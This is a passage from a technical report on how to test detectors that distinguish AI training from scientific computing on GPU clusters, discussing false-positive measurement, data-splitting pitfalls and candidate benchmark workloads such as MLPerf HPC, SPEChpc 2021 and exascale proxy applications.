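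The false-positive rate on idle GPUs also varied from day to day. The full reference flagged 0.1% of idle windows on one day and 9% on the next. A tester who records each program once, in one afternoon, cannot measure this variation.

All five of the flagged text-generation windows were the first in their runs. Tang and colleagues' best random forest for identifying network architectures also did worse at the start of jobs. It was 93% accurate on a minute from the middle of each job but 82% accurate on the first minute, possibly because loading and preparing data looks much the same for every network. If start-up causes more false positives than steady operation, a site with many short jobs will have a higher rate than a test on long runs suggests. A recording that begins when a kernel is already looping has no start-up phase, so it can't be used to test for these false positives.

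Settings can also change how closely a program resembles training. Rahman and Tajdari measured the arithmetic intensity (arithmetic operations per byte moved from memory) of 286 inference configurations on an H100, and 101 of them (35%) fell within the range for training. Increasing the batch size, the number of images processed at once, moved image classifiers into that range. They concluded that a detector has to look at how the signal changes over time. The result also means that a suite with one batch size per model can miss the settings most likely to cause a false positive.

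Changing the hardware has a similar effect. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted their classifier to data from one consumer GPU, its accuracy on datacentre GPUs often fell below 50%. But when they fitted it to eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy was at least 99.4% on undisguised work. Fitting a classifier to a broader range of programs might similarly reduce false positives, but nobody has tried this with scientific applications.

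Narrow data can also make the threshold fragile. Kimpson's conventional classifier gave a score of exactly zero to 98.8% of the windows used to set its threshold, so the usual rule put the threshold at zero. The classifier then flagged any window that its first stage classed as AI work if even one of the 500 trees in its second stage voted for training. It flagged only 1.5% of text generation on the test day, but a small change in the work could raise that rate sharply. A tester can check for this problem by counting the negatives that score close to the threshold, and should add harder programs if there are none.

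### Splitting by window, run or application

Researchers fit a classifier on one part of their data and test it on another. How they divide the data determines which error rate they measure.

Splitting by window is the weakest test. Rahman and Tajdari's windows overlap by half, so a classifier tested this way would be scored on windows that largely repeat the data it was fitted on. Splitting by run, as they did, prevents this, but the fitting data can still include another run of the same program, perhaps with the same inputs. Splitting by application prevents that too, because it puts all runs of a program in either the fitting data or the test data.

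Suppose a suite has 20 non-training programs with ten runs each, and two of the programs have a rhythm much like that of training. The tester first splits the data by run, so the fitting data contain about eight runs of each program, including the two lookalikes, all labelled as negatives. The classifier can learn quirks of the lookalikes, such as their exact memory use, and correctly leave their remaining runs unflagged, which gives a measured false-positive rate of 0%. The tester then holds out each program in turn. The classifier now has no examples of the program under test, and it flags both lookalikes, so the measured rate is 2 out of 20, or 10%.

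Both figures are correct. The 0% applies to a site that runs only those 20 programs, which is roughly what happens when an operator declares all its work in advance and the verifier records it. The 10% is a better guide to a site with programs that the tester has never run, and a regulator who applies one detector to many sites should expect many such programs.

Rahman and Tajdari did both kinds of test. With a split by run and data from all nine GPU models, their classifier was 100% accurate on undisguised work. When they held out one undisguised workload at a time, its average accuracy on the missing workload was 97.6%. (The 3.06% false-positive rate is from a split by run over nearly all their data, including disguised training, so it isn't directly comparable with either figure.)

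The 97.6% is the most relevant published result for unfamiliar programs, but it averages over training, inference and everything else, so it is not a false-positive rate. By their larger count, Rahman and Tajdari had 93 undisguised workloads: 34 of training, 40 of inference and 19 others. If each workload has equal weight, an average error of 2.4% is equivalent to getting about two workloads completely wrong and the other 91 right. If both were among the 19 others, the false-positive rate for that group would be about 12%. The published average doesn't show whether this happened.

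Holding out one workload may also be too easy a test. The inference set includes several sizes of Qwen 2.5, so if each size counts as a separate workload, the classifier still trains on models similar to the held-out one. A stricter test would hold out a whole family, such as every molecular dynamics program or every code that solves fluid flow on a grid. Gargiulo and Kulp hold out all the recordings of a language model together, which guards against memorising individual models, but their non-AI negatives are all the same kind of looped kernel.

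Gargiulo and Kulp provide a small measured example of how testing a threshold on the programs used to set it understates false positives. They added a rule to their detector that looks for the brief dip in current during an optimiser update, and set its threshold to the lowest value that flagged none of their inference or non-AI recordings. The rule therefore adds no false positives on those recordings. When they set the threshold on some of the recordings and tested it on the rest, the rule added 0.6 percentage points to the false-positive rate in one setting and 2.5 in another. The test recordings still came from the same collection of programs, so the increase could be larger for a full application.

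A job in the Supercloud data can use many GPUs, and Tang and colleagues have more than 17,000 GPU recordings from 3,430 jobs. They use 80% of the recordings for fitting and 20% for testing. If they split the recordings without keeping each job together, recordings from different GPUs working on the same job at the same moment can end up in both sets. Simulations on many GPUs would raise the same problem in a benchmark suite, so the tester should keep all recordings from one job in the same set.

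Splitting by application reduces the number of independent tests from thousands of windows to a few dozen programs at most, so the calculated uncertainty in the rate is much larger. The same uncertainty exists when the data is split by window or run, but the calculation understates it.

### The same mistake in network security and medicine

Network security researchers have also faced this problem. MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran evaluations for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in 1998 and 1999 to test how well software could find attacks in network traffic. The normal traffic was synthetic, designed to resemble traffic at US Air Force bases. John McHugh argued in a 2000 critique that the evaluators had not shown that this traffic would set off false alarms as often as real traffic does. Real networks carry a lot of malformed and misdirected data that looks strange but is harmless, and a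 generator that produces only clean traffic leaves it out.

Kimpson and colleagues have the same problem with simulated inference. They accept that their false-positive rate is guaranteed only if a real facility's normal load resembles their model, and they recommend that a verifier set the threshold on training-free recordings from the facility. This would remove the dependence on the simulation, provided the verifier can be sure the recordings contain no training.

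In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning had produced so few working intrusion detectors despite its success in other fields. Part of their answer was that normal network traffic is extremely varied. Kimpson cites them for the point that anomalies are hard to detect when permitted behaviour is open-ended. To get around this, Kimpson suggests that an agreement could require operators to declare every workload, so that any undeclared workload would be an anomaly by rule.

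Declaring workloads narrows the range of negatives, but the verifier still has to record everything in that range. When Kimpson left prompt processing out of the reference, the monitor flagged all prompt processing, even though it was declared work. A company that serves many models under changing demand would have far more to record than the study's one model and idle chip, and Kimpson did not test how the work of recording would grow.

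In medicine, the problem is called spectrum bias, which David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described in 1978. Early studies of a diagnostic test often compare people who have advanced disease with healthy volunteers, and the test produces few false positives among the volunteers. In a clinic, many people without the disease have another illness, which may also trigger a positive result. For example, smoking and liver disease can raise carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker for bowel cancer.

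Testing a detector on idle GPUs and looped sorting routines is like testing a diagnostic on healthy volunteers, while a fluid simulation that synchronises thousands of GPUs every second is like a patient with a different illness. Medical researchers reduce spectrum bias by enrolling patients with suspicious symptoms in the order they arrive at a clinic. A detector tester could similarly take jobs from a supercomputing centre's queue in the order they run, and add more large synchronised jobs if the queue contains too few.

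## MLPerf HPC: neural networks trained on scientific data

Some jobs at supercomputing centres train neural networks, usually on scientific data such as simulation output. MLPerf HPC packages four such jobs as benchmarks. They count as positives if a detector is meant to find any neural network training, but usually as negatives if it is meant to find only the training that a policy covers.

### What the suite times, and whether anyone still runs it

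The suite's main measure is time to train, which is how long a team takes to train a network to a fixed quality target. The data start in the centre's shared storage, and the clock starts when the program first touches them, so the result includes the time spent copying terabytes to the training machines. Because random starting weights make some runs longer than others, Farrell and colleagues required ten runs of CosmoFlow and five of DeepCAM, and averaged the times after dropping the fastest and slowest.

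The 2021 round added a second measure, throughput, according to insideHPC's *MLPerf Releases Results for HPC v1.0 ML Training Benchmark* (2021). A team trains many copies of a network at once and reports how many the machine finishes training per minute.

The two measures would produce very different power readings at the building's input. A time-to-train run can put thousands of chips on one job, so that their power draw rises and falls together. By contrast, NVIDIA's *Tuning AI Infrastructure Performance with MLPerf HPC v2.0 Benchmarks* describes a throughput entry that trained 128 copies of CosmoFlow at the same time, each on four machines. Nothing keeps separate copies synchronized once they are training, so their power fluctuations would partly cancel in the total. Testers of facility-level detectors should run both measures to see how scientific training is classified.

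MLCommons published results every year from 2020 to 2023. The last round, v3.0, had over 30 results from eight organisations, a 50% increase in participation over the previous year according to MLCommons (2023). *October 21, 2024 HPC Working Group Meeting* (MLCommons, 2024) records that the organisers cancelled v4.0 for lack of submissions and planned to close the working group and offer its benchmarks to a sister group for science. The two groups had merged by February 2025, and the newest results repository that MLCommons (2025) listed was still v3.0. MLCommons' *2025 Summary* describes a catalogue of benchmarks and a guide to designing them, but no new round.

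The suite is therefore an archive with public code. It still suits a detector test, which needs working programs rather than up-to-date rankings. NHR-Verein's *Mini Tutorial Using MLPerf at JSC* covers all four tasks at the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany, on hardware that includes NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips, which are newer than any used in the first rounds. However, nobody is adding new kinds of model to the suite.

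### CosmoFlow

CosmoFlow estimates four cosmological parameters, including the density of matter in the universe, from maps of dark matter. Cosmologists can't observe many universes with known parameter values, so they simulate them. An N-body simulation follows a large number of particles as gravity pulls them together. The benchmark's makers count the particles in each cell of a three-dimensional grid, then cut the grid into cubes with 128 cells on a side and four channels for different redshifts. Each training example thus has about 8.4 million input values, compared with 8,000 for an 8,000-token passage of text.

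The 3D convolutional network slides small filters through the cube to find local patterns. It has five convolutional layers, each followed by a pooling step that halves every side of the cube. If the convolutions preserve the size, the cube shrinks from 128 cells on a side to 4. Three ordinary layers turn what remains into the four estimates. The program compares these with the values used in the simulation, then completes the usual training step using stochastic gradient descent.

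Farrell and colleagues don't give the network's parameter count. Their layer sizes imply about 1.6 million parameters, but they also measured an average message of 22 MB between GPUs on one machine, which would hold 5.5 million 32-bit numbers. It isn't clear why the two estimates differ. Either way, the network is much smaller than the small language model in Kimpson's recordings, which has 168 million parameters.

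The dataset was 5.1 TB in the first round. By the 2022 round, NVIDIA was loading about 9 TB in more than a million files.

Most teams gave each chip a full copy of the network and one or two cubes per step. In *CosmoFlow*, Mathuriya, Bard and colleagues (2018) trained the original version this way on 8,192 nodes of a supercomputer, with 77% parallel efficiency. The benchmark version is harder to spread across many chips because training became unreliable with more than about 512 cubes per step. The team on Fugaku, a Japanese machine without GPUs, got around this limit by splitting each cube between as many as 16 processors. Neighbouring processors then had to swap values along their shared boundary, as they do at every time step of a fluid simulation, as well as perform the all-reduce used in training.

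Numerical precision also varied. The team on ABCI, another Japanese machine, switched from 32-bit arithmetic to mixed precision, which uses 16 bits for much of the computation. This made training 1.77 times faster on a single GPU. A detector that treats 16-bit arithmetic as a sign of training might respond differently to the two versions.

### DeepCAM

DeepCAM finds extreme weather in the output of a climate model. Each example is a map of 1,152 by 768 points with 16 channels of climate data. The network labels every point as tropical cyclone, atmospheric river (a long, narrow band of moist air) or background. The correct labels come from a rule-based program, not human experts.

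The first half of the network, the encoder, compresses the map into a smaller grid of features, and the second half, the decoder, expands them into a full-size map of labels. About 95% of points are background, so a network that labelled everything as background would be about 95% accurate but miss both rare classes. The training objective therefore gives more weight to errors on the two rare classes. The target is an overlap score of 0.82 between the predicted and correct regions.

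DeepCAM is bigger than CosmoFlow. Farrell and colleagues measured its messages at 225 MB on Summit, a US supercomputer, which would hold about 56 million 32-bit parameters. DeepCAM has 8.8 TB of data, and in the 2020 round each GPU processed two maps per step. The teams on Cori and ABCI both used only data parallelism. The rules allow two optimisers, including AdamW, which is common in language-model training. CosmoFlow's optimiser is simpler and stores less information for each weight.

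The US Exascale Computing Project's *mlperf-deepcam* lists the same program as a proxy application. Testers who combine suites should check for duplicates like this so that they don't count one program twice.

### OpenCatalyst and OpenFold

MLCommons later added two tasks that use different kinds of neural network. OpenCatalyst trains a graph neural network, which treats atoms as points joined by edges, to model how molecules interact with catalysts. Its 300 GB of data fit in the memory of one large machine, and NVIDIA loaded them in 10 to 15 seconds, so file reading has little effect on training once it starts.

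OpenCatalyst's workload is uneven, unlike CosmoFlow's and DeepCAM's, because its molecules differ in size. Some GPUs therefore finish a step early and wait for the others. NVIDIA reports that this waiting wasted 32% of the computing time when it spread one job over many GPUs, and that it reduced the waste by distributing the molecules better. The original program also launches more than 10,000 kernels, many of them matrix multiplications too small to fill a GPU, and NVIDIA cut the number by over 90% by merging them. The original and tuned versions train the same network but probably have different power traces, so a tester should record which version ran.

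OpenFold, added in 2023, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It is Columbia University's open reproduction of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on attention, the operation at the centre of language models, so OpenFold is the closest of the four to a transformer.

### How the hardware behaves

Farrell and colleagues measured memory, network and file traffic on five supercomputers in separate short runs, using a quarter of the CosmoFlow data. The chips date from 2016 to 2020.

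| Task and machine | Chips in the network test | Memory traffic (GB/s) | Network traffic (GB/s) | Message size (MB) | File reading per worker (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmoFlow, ABCI | 512 V100 GPUs | 335 | 3.4 | 20 | 1.7 |
| CosmoFlow, Fugaku | 512 A64FX CPUs | 111 | 0.8 | 22 | 2.6 |
| CosmoFlow, Piz Daint | 256 P100 GPUs | not given | 1.9 | 2 | 0.5 |
| CosmoFlow, Summit | 510 V100 GPUs | 233 | 2.2 | 22 | 1.5 |
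| CosmoFlow, ThetaGPU | 128 A100 GPUs | 195 | 2.0 | 15 | 2.0 |
| DeepCAM, ABCI | 512 V100 GPUs | 153 | 3.7 | 38 | 2.4 |
| DeepCAM, Summit | 510 V100 GPUs | 255 | 4.5 | 225 | not given |

The researchers used different measuring tools on different machines, so small differences between rows mean little, but the large ones show how much the software matters. Piz Daint's messages are a tenth of the usual size because its team chose to send gradients in smaller pieces. Mixed precision cut CosmoFlow's memory traffic on ABCI from 427 to 335 GB/s, even though training ran faster.

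Communication took between 10% and 40% of total time as the jobs grew, and it limited how far they could scale. When the ABCI team went from 512 to 2,048 GPUs, training ran at 63% of the speed that perfect scaling would give, while evaluation, which needs little communication, ran at 98%.

The training steps per second equal each GPU's throughput divided by the number of examples it processes per step. The table lists this rate for the 2020 results.

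| Run | GPUs (all V100) | Steps per second | Share of time in evaluation | Time to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmoFlow, Cori | 64 | 12 | 12% | 365 minutes |
| CosmoFlow, ABCI | 512 | 27 | 4% | 34 minutes |
| CosmoFlow, ABCI (modified training) | 2,048 | 17 | 3% | 13 minutes |
| DeepCAM, Cori | 64 | 1.8 | 36% | 139 minutes |
| DeepCAM, ABCI | 1,024 | 2.6 | 4% | 12 minutes |

All five runs are faster than the band of 0.3 to 1.7 steps per second that Kimpson and colleagues search with their facility meter, so their test might miss them unless an unfiltered meter recorded the fast rhythm as a slow one. DeepCAM is close to the band. With four maps per GPU instead of two, and the same throughput, the ABCI run would take about 1.3 steps per second and fall inside it, so a result from a single batch size would be weak evidence about DeepCAM in general.

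**Evaluation.** The program periodically stops training to check the network on data it hasn't learned from. During these checks, the chips do inference. On Cori, DeepCAM spent 36% of its time this way because the rules required a check after a fixed number of steps, and small batches meant more steps. At the published speeds, each check lasted about 67 seconds, long enough for two consecutive 30-second windows, the length that Rahman and Tajdari use. As with hybrid simulations, the program needs to log when each check starts and stops, or a detector that correctly reports inference will seem to have missed training.

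The share of time spent copying and reading data depends more on the site than on the task. Copying the data to local storage took less than 5% of the time to target in every CosmoFlow run in the first round, but about 19% in DeepCAM's run on ABCI. After copying, reading can overlap with computing. Farrell and colleagues estimate that DeepCAM on ABCI needed 12.8 seconds to read data in a 99.6-second epoch (one pass through the data).

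A site that doesn't copy the data first can get a very different result. In *Benchmarking Machine Learning Applications on Heterogeneous Architecture using Reframe*, Rae, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran CosmoFlow, DeepCAM and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on four GPUs at a time in Edinburgh. On NVIDIA A100s, ResNet-50 spent 79% of its time computing, CosmoFlow 49% and DeepCAM only 14%, with the rest spent moving data to the GPUs. On AMD MI210s attached to another file system, CosmoFlow fell to 15% and DeepCAM rose to 55%. Rae and colleagues think a slow file system and machines shared with other users explain part of the difference, and note that loading the data in advance would help.

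For a detector, DeepCAM at 14% is almost a different workload from DeepCAM with its data already in place. At 14%, the GPUs would spend most of each epoch waiting for data, and the power trace would probably show short bursts as each batch arrived. A suite should include both cases because both are legitimate ways to run the program.

Benchmark teams usually avoid the second condition. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues, 2025) points out that supercomputer benchmarks often run with exclusive access to the hardware, which doesn't reflect machines shared by many users. The first round of MLPerf HPC has an example of the difference: CosmoFlow's speed varied unusually widely on Frontera, where the program read its data throughout training from a file system that thousands of other people could use.

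### What these tasks add to a detector test

A classifier fitted mostly to language models may have learned features of language models that are unrelated to training. A likely example is traffic between the GPU and its host computer, which Rahman and Tajdari's detector uses as an input. On ABCI, each GPU took in about 27 CosmoFlow cubes a second at 16 MB each, or over 400 MB of input every second, while a language model's text amounts to a few kilobytes per step. A classifier that had learned to associate low host traffic with training would tend to miss CosmoFlow more often than one that had learned to ignore host traffic.

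A detector could also look for the optimiser update, which Gargiulo and Kulp found to be the most recognisable part of a training step. The update takes time in proportion to the number of parameters, and CosmoFlow has few. Even with 5.5 million parameters, an update would move only about 100 MB through memory, which takes about a tenth of a millisecond at a V100's peak speed of roughly 900 GB/s. The whole step takes 38 milliseconds. Fixed overheads would lengthen the update, but the dip in current would still be brief. DeepCAM's update is more substantial; NVIDIA saved about 3% of the total run time by using a faster one. Nobody has published recordings of either program from a current probe, so it is unknown whether a detector built around the update would catch both programs, only DeepCAM, or neither.

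These results would measure recall on the technical question and *r* on the policy question, where *r* is the share of exempt training that a detector flags. The earlier formula needs *r*, and no detector study has measured it on scientific networks. The runs are small enough to be exempt from a size-based rule. The largest GPU run in the table used 451 GPU-hours. At the V100's peak speed of about 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second, that is at most about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1/500 of the lowest EU threshold.

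A detector test doesn't need to train a model to the benchmark's target, so computing time needn't be an obstacle. It needs telemetry only from the start-up phase, a few epochs and at least one evaluation. A single CosmoFlow run to the target on ABCI used 293 GPU-hours, more than the 117 used in Rahman and Tajdari's whole study. Rae and colleagues measured only the time per epoch, because full runs take long and vary a lot.

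### Newer benchmarks that could fill the gaps

The four tasks reflect how scientists used neural networks between about 2018 and 2021. Since then, researchers have moved much of their work on weather, proteins and materials to large transformers, which OpenFold only partly represents. The newer models are also much larger. ORBIT, a climate transformer from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, has a version with 113 billion parameters, about 2,000 times as many as DeepCAM.

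Large convolutional networks are still in use, so CosmoFlow isn't obsolete. *Neural network scaling and generalization for 3D strain fields in heterogeneous materials* (2026) describes a network that predicts how concrete deforms. The network was trained on volumes with 256 cells on a side, eight times as many cells as a CosmoFlow cube, and replaces a conventional solver based on Fourier transforms. A tester could run the solver and the training job on the same material to get a negative and a positive from the same field of science.

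*ScaFFold*, a benchmark from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in the US, imitates the training of networks that stand in for large three-dimensional simulations. It exercises file reading, computing and communication together. It can run at a range of problem sizes, so a tester could start with one machine and move up to a cluster. That makes it the most natural successor to CosmoFlow in a detector suite. LLNL's *Benchmark Overview* lists it beside training for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters. Running both on the same cluster would let a tester measure scientific training and large language-model training with the same meters.

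*Fracture-Bench* (2026) would help test whether the type of network affects detection. It compares five networks that predict how materials crack, including a Fourier neural operator, which does part of its computation on the frequencies in the data, and a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into a prediction. All five receive the same inputs and computing budget, so differences in data or budget could not explain why a detector flagged some and missed others.

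Testers can search MLCommons' *Index of Benchmarks* for workloads from other fields. It still lists the four MLPerf HPC tasks, along with newer entries on molecules, materials and differential equations. Many entries are unsuitable because they test how well a finished model answers questions and involve no training. Others provide a dataset and an accuracy score but little detail on how to run the job on many chips, which a detector tester most needs to specify.

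Von Laszewski and colleagues, several of whom also worked on MLPerf HPC, argue that any fixed benchmark falls behind as models change, so benchmarks should be updated continually. Another reason to update benchmarks used to test detectors is that some newer scientific models train in much the same way as large language models. A model like the largest ORBIT doesn't fit on one GPU, so its developers split the network between GPUs, which then exchange data during the forward and backward passes as well as after them. Scientific transformers are therefore the exempt jobs that a detector is most likely to confuse with covered training, and CosmoFlow and DeepCAM can't substitute for them. Where no packaged benchmark exists, a tester could run the public training code of a current weather or protein model for a few hundred steps.

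## SPEC HPC codes and exascale proxy applications

Unlike the MLPerf HPC tasks, the simulations in SPEChpc 2021 and the exascale proxy applications contain no neural network, so they are negatives on both the technical and policy questions.

### The nine SPEChpc codes

SPEChpc 2021 is a set of nine scientific programs that SPEC distributes as source code, free to non-commercial users. SPEC groups them into four suites by problem size.

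| Suite | Codes | Processes | Memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 9 | 1–256 | 60 GB |
| Small | 9 | 64–1,024 | 480 GB |
| Medium | 6 | 256–4,096 | 4 TB |
| Large | 6 | 2,048–32,768 | 14.5 TB |

A process is one running copy of the program, and the copies exchange messages through MPI, the standard message-passing library. On GPU machines, each process usually controls one GPU. The Large problems would fit in the memory of about 180 GPUs with 80 GB each, but the codes can run on many more. *First Experiences in Performance Benchmarking with the New SPEChpc 2021 Suites* (Brunst, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2022) lists runs of the two larger suites on between 1,050 and 16,800 GPUs of the Summit supercomputer, which are enough GPUs for a test with a facility meter.

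All nine codes run with MPI alone, or with OpenMP or OpenACC added to divide the work among the cores or accelerators in each machine. *SPEChpc 2021 Benchmark Suites for Modern HPC Systems* (Li, Bobyr and colleagues, 2022) explains the rules for official results. A "base" result uses the same programming model and compiler settings for every code, while a "peak" result can tune each code separately. Teams run each code at least twice, and SPEC reviews submissions for two weeks. Detector testers don't need the speed score, but they can follow the base rules to get a configuration that another laboratory can repeat. The suite doesn't support power-efficiency measurements, so testers have to collect all power data themselves.

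The table draws on *SPEChpc 2021 Benchmarks on Ice Lake and Sapphire Rapids Infiniband Clusters* (Afzal, Hager and Wellein, 2023), which ran all nine codes on two clusters of Intel CPUs. The last column is an inference from how each code works, because no detector study reports results for these codes.

| Code | Numerical method | Limiting resource | Repeating cycle | Possible resemblance to training |
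|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBM | Lattice Boltzmann fluid flow | Mostly arithmetic | Move particles between cells, then collide them | Heavy arithmetic alternates with a memory-bound phase |
| SOMA | Monte Carlo moves of polymer chains | Network | Move polymers, then combine results | Local work followed by a large all-reduce |
| TeaLeaf | Implicit heat conduction | Memory bandwidth | Many solver iterations per time step | Frequent but tiny all-reduces |
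| CloverLeaf | Explicit compressible flow | Memory bandwidth | One update of the grid per time step | All-reduce at each step |
| Minisweep | Radiation transport | Arithmetic, waiting for neighbours | Sweeps across the grid from each corner | Slight, because processes start in turn |
| POT3D | Solver for the sun's magnetic field | Memory bandwidth | Solver iterations, with no time steps | Frequent but tiny all-reduces |
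| SPH-EXA | Fluid as moving particles | Arithmetic | Find neighbours, calculate forces, move | Near-maximum power, with all-reduces |
| HPGMG-FV | Multigrid solver | Memory bandwidth | From fine grids to coarse ones and back | Power may dip on the coarse grids |
| miniWeather | Finite-volume atmosphere | Mixed | One update of the air per time step | Steady cycle, but no all-reduce |

SOMA's structure is the most like that of training. Each process moves its own share of the polymers, and the processes then sum the resulting densities so that all of them start the next step with the same totals. Data-parallel training similarly divides the examples among processes and sums their gradients. Henschel and Melesse Vergara's *Overview of SPEC HPC Benchmarks and Details of the SPEChpc 2021 Benchmark* (2023) reports that SOMA spends about 57% of its time in MPI on 224 CPU processes, compared with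 4% to 17% for the other eight codes.

SPEC left SOMA, Minisweep and SPH-EXA out of the Medium and Large suites, partly because they contain operations, such as all-reduce, that scale poorly. A tester who uses only the Large suite on a big cluster would therefore not run SOMA, the code most likely to cause a false positive.

TeaLeaf and POT3D also use all-reduce, but their solvers use it to refine an estimate, combining a few numbers from every process at each iteration, up to 5,000 times per time step in TeaLeaf. Training combines millions of numbers about once a second. A detector that counted all-reduces might mistake these codes for training, but one that measured network traffic or power probably would not.

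Average power is a poor way to tell these codes from AI training. SPH-EXA drew 97–98% of the processor's rated limit on the two types of CPU that Afzal and colleagues tested, and even SOMA drew 85–89%. Arithmetic precision is more distinctive, since Brunst and colleagues found that all nine codes use 64-bit arithmetic almost exclusively. That makes the suite a slightly too easy test for detectors, because some simulations now use 32-bit or 16-bit arithmetic to run faster on GPUs. A tester would have to find those simulations elsewhere.

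SPEC has been working on a successor to SPEChpc 2021, which uses strong scaling, meaning the problem stays the same size however many chips share it. The new suite would use weak scaling, in which the problem grows with the machine. This would help detector testers because each chip's work, and so the length of each step, would stay roughly constant as the job grew. SPEC (2022) noted that about half of the present codes cannot scale this way and asked outside researchers for candidates. SPEC stopped accepting them in July 2023, but its list of current suites still shows no successor.

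### How often the cycle repeats

A detector that searches for a rhythm is sensitive to how often a program repeats its cycle, and this depends on the machine as much as on the program. SPEC's published results give enough information to estimate it:

steps per second = number of steps × speed ratio / reference time

The speed ratio compares the machine with SPEC's reference system, a CPU cluster in Dresden. In an example from SPEC's overview of the suite, the Tiny version of LBM took 2,250 seconds on the reference system and 444 seconds on a newer one, a ratio of about 5.07. Afzal and colleagues list 600 steps for this problem, so the reference system completed 0.27 steps a second and the newer one 1.35. The first rate is just below Kimpson and colleagues' search band of 0.3–1.7 Hz, and the second is well inside it. LBM would fall in the band on any machine that finishes the problem in about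 6 to 33 minutes.

Other codes need faster machines to bring their steps into the band. The Tiny version of SPH-EXA has only 80 steps, and SPEC designed each problem to take roughly 15 to 30 minutes on the reference system. If SPH-EXA took 30 minutes, its steps would fall in the band only on a machine about 7 to 38 times faster than the reference system.

Adding chips also changes the rhythm, because the problem size is fixed. On the Frontera supercomputer, Brunst and colleagues cut the Large version of LBM from 999 seconds on 140 machines to 150 seconds on 1,024, so each step became 6.7 times shorter. The top of the search band is only 5.7 times its bottom, so a tester could move a code all the way through the band by changing the number of machines. A report that LBM was not flagged therefore means little unless it also gives the number of chips used.

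Small changes in conditions can matter almost as much. When Afzal and colleagues went from 58 to 59 processes, Minisweep lost 75% of its speed because its messages queued up, so its cycle would take four times as long. In Dresden, an operating system fault occasionally doubled TeaLeaf's run time by slowing very few processes to half speed while the rest waited. A tester should therefore repeat runs on different machines and with several process counts.

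### One time step of LBM

LBM simulates a fluid on a two-dimensional grid. For each cell, the program stores how much of the fluid is moving at each of 37 velocities. A time step has four parts:

1. **Exchange.** Processes swap the cells along their shared edges. On a GPU cluster, power dips briefly if the GPUs have to wait for the data.
2. **Propagate.** The program moves each of the 37 amounts to the cell that its velocity points to. This involves a lot of memory traffic and almost no arithmetic, so the GPU probably draws a moderate amount of power.
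3. **Collide.** The program works out how the amounts that have arrived in each cell redistribute themselves. This takes about 6,600 arithmetic operations per cell, and power rises to its peak.
4. **Barrier.** Every process waits until the slowest one has finished. Power falls on the GPUs that finish early.

The published specifications of an NVIDIA A100 with 80 GB of memory give a rough estimate of the time per step. The Tiny grid has 4,096 × 16,384 cells, or about 67 million. Reading and writing 37 eight-byte numbers per cell moves about 40 GB, which takes about 20 milliseconds at 2 TB a second. The collisions need about 4.4 × 10^11 operations, or 46 milliseconds at the chip's peak of 9.7 × 10^12 64-bit operations a second. A step on one GPU therefore takes at least 66 milliseconds, so the power trace would repeat at most 15 times a second.

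A current probe on the GPU would easily pick up this cycle. Memory bandwidth limits the propagate phase, so Gargiulo and Kulp's detector might misclassify it as an optimiser update. However, propagation takes up about 30% of each LBM step, while the optimiser update is usually a much smaller part of a training step. Whether the detector would distinguish the two is unknown, and LBM would be a good test.

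The facility meter would probably average out the cycle. A larger grid would slow the cycle, but GPU memory limits the grid's size. If the program keeps two copies of the grid, 80 GB holds about 135 million cells, and a step would take about 130 milliseconds at peak speeds. Even at half those speeds, LBM would complete nearly four steps a second, more than twice the top of the search band. The same program can therefore be inside the band on CPUs and outside it on GPUs. A facility meter measures both, so tests of the meter should include any CPU clusters behind it.

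The CPU trace might be flatter than the four phases suggest. Afzal and colleagues estimate that their chips draw 40–50% of their rated power with no cores active, which leaves less room for swings. Waiting doesn't necessarily save power either, since adding cores to Minisweep increased the power draw even when its processes spent most of their time waiting for messages. The barrier at the end of each LBM step might therefore be barely visible in a CPU cluster's power trace. Afzal and colleagues also consider the barrier unnecessary because it only synchronizes the processes. A research group could remove it from its own version, and the rhythm would then depend on neighbouring processes waiting for each other's data.

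### Proxies from the Exascale Computing Project

A proxy application imitates another program, called its parent. In *A Cosine Similarity Methodology to Characterize Proxy-Parent Application Correspondence*, Kuehn, Cook and colleagues (2020) describe real applications as having 100,000 to 1 million lines of code and proxies as having 1,000 to 100,000, with as few outside libraries as possible. By that measure, eight of the nine SPEChpc codes are the size of proxies. The exception is POT3D, whose 495,000 lines include a library for reading and writing files.

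The US Exascale Computing Project's proxy applications cover types of simulation that SPEChpc has few or no examples of. As before, the last column is an inference.

| Proxy and parent | Main computation | Limiting resource | Repeating cycle | Possible resemblance to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExaMiniMD (LAMMPS) | Forces between nearby atoms | Arithmetic | Calculate forces, move atoms, swap boundary atoms | Periodic rebuilding of neighbour lists |
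| XSBench (OpenMC) | Look-ups of how likely neutrons are to collide | Memory delays | None, only continuous look-ups | Slight |
| Nekbone (Nek5000) | Solver for high-order finite elements | Memory bandwidth and network | Solver iterations with sums over all processes | Frequent but tiny all-reduces |
| miniAMR (codes with adaptive meshes) | Averages over neighbouring cells | Memory bandwidth and network | Time steps, with pauses to rebuild the mesh | Regular pauses across all chips |

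Molecular dynamics programs can have a slow periodic pattern as well as a fast one. At each time step, ExaMiniMD calculates the force on every atom from the atoms nearby and moves the atoms slightly. To avoid searching for nearby atoms at every step, it keeps a list of each atom's neighbours and rebuilds it periodically. Suppose a simulation runs at 30 steps a second and rebuilds its lists every 20 steps. The steps are too fast for the facility meter, but the rebuilds happen 1.5 times a second, which is inside the band. Rebuilding uses memory more heavily than the force calculation, so it could produce a small dip in power each time, and these dips add up if thousands of GPUs rebuild their lists together.

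A program with an adaptive mesh has a less stable rhythm. It uses small cells around features such as shock waves and large ones elsewhere. Every few steps it stops to refine some regions, coarsen others and move blocks between chips to balance the work. As a shock wave grows, the program needs more cells and the steps take longer. A mesh that grows slowly might score well in Kimpson and colleagues' test, but one that changes abruptly would probably score badly. A tester could try both with miniAMR by changing how fast its simulated objects move through the mesh.

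XSBench, at the other extreme, has no time steps. It looks up nuclear data at random places in memory, so its power draw should be nearly flat. It adds little to a test of rhythm detection, but a detector that relies on average memory use could still misclassify it as training.

### What a small program leaves out

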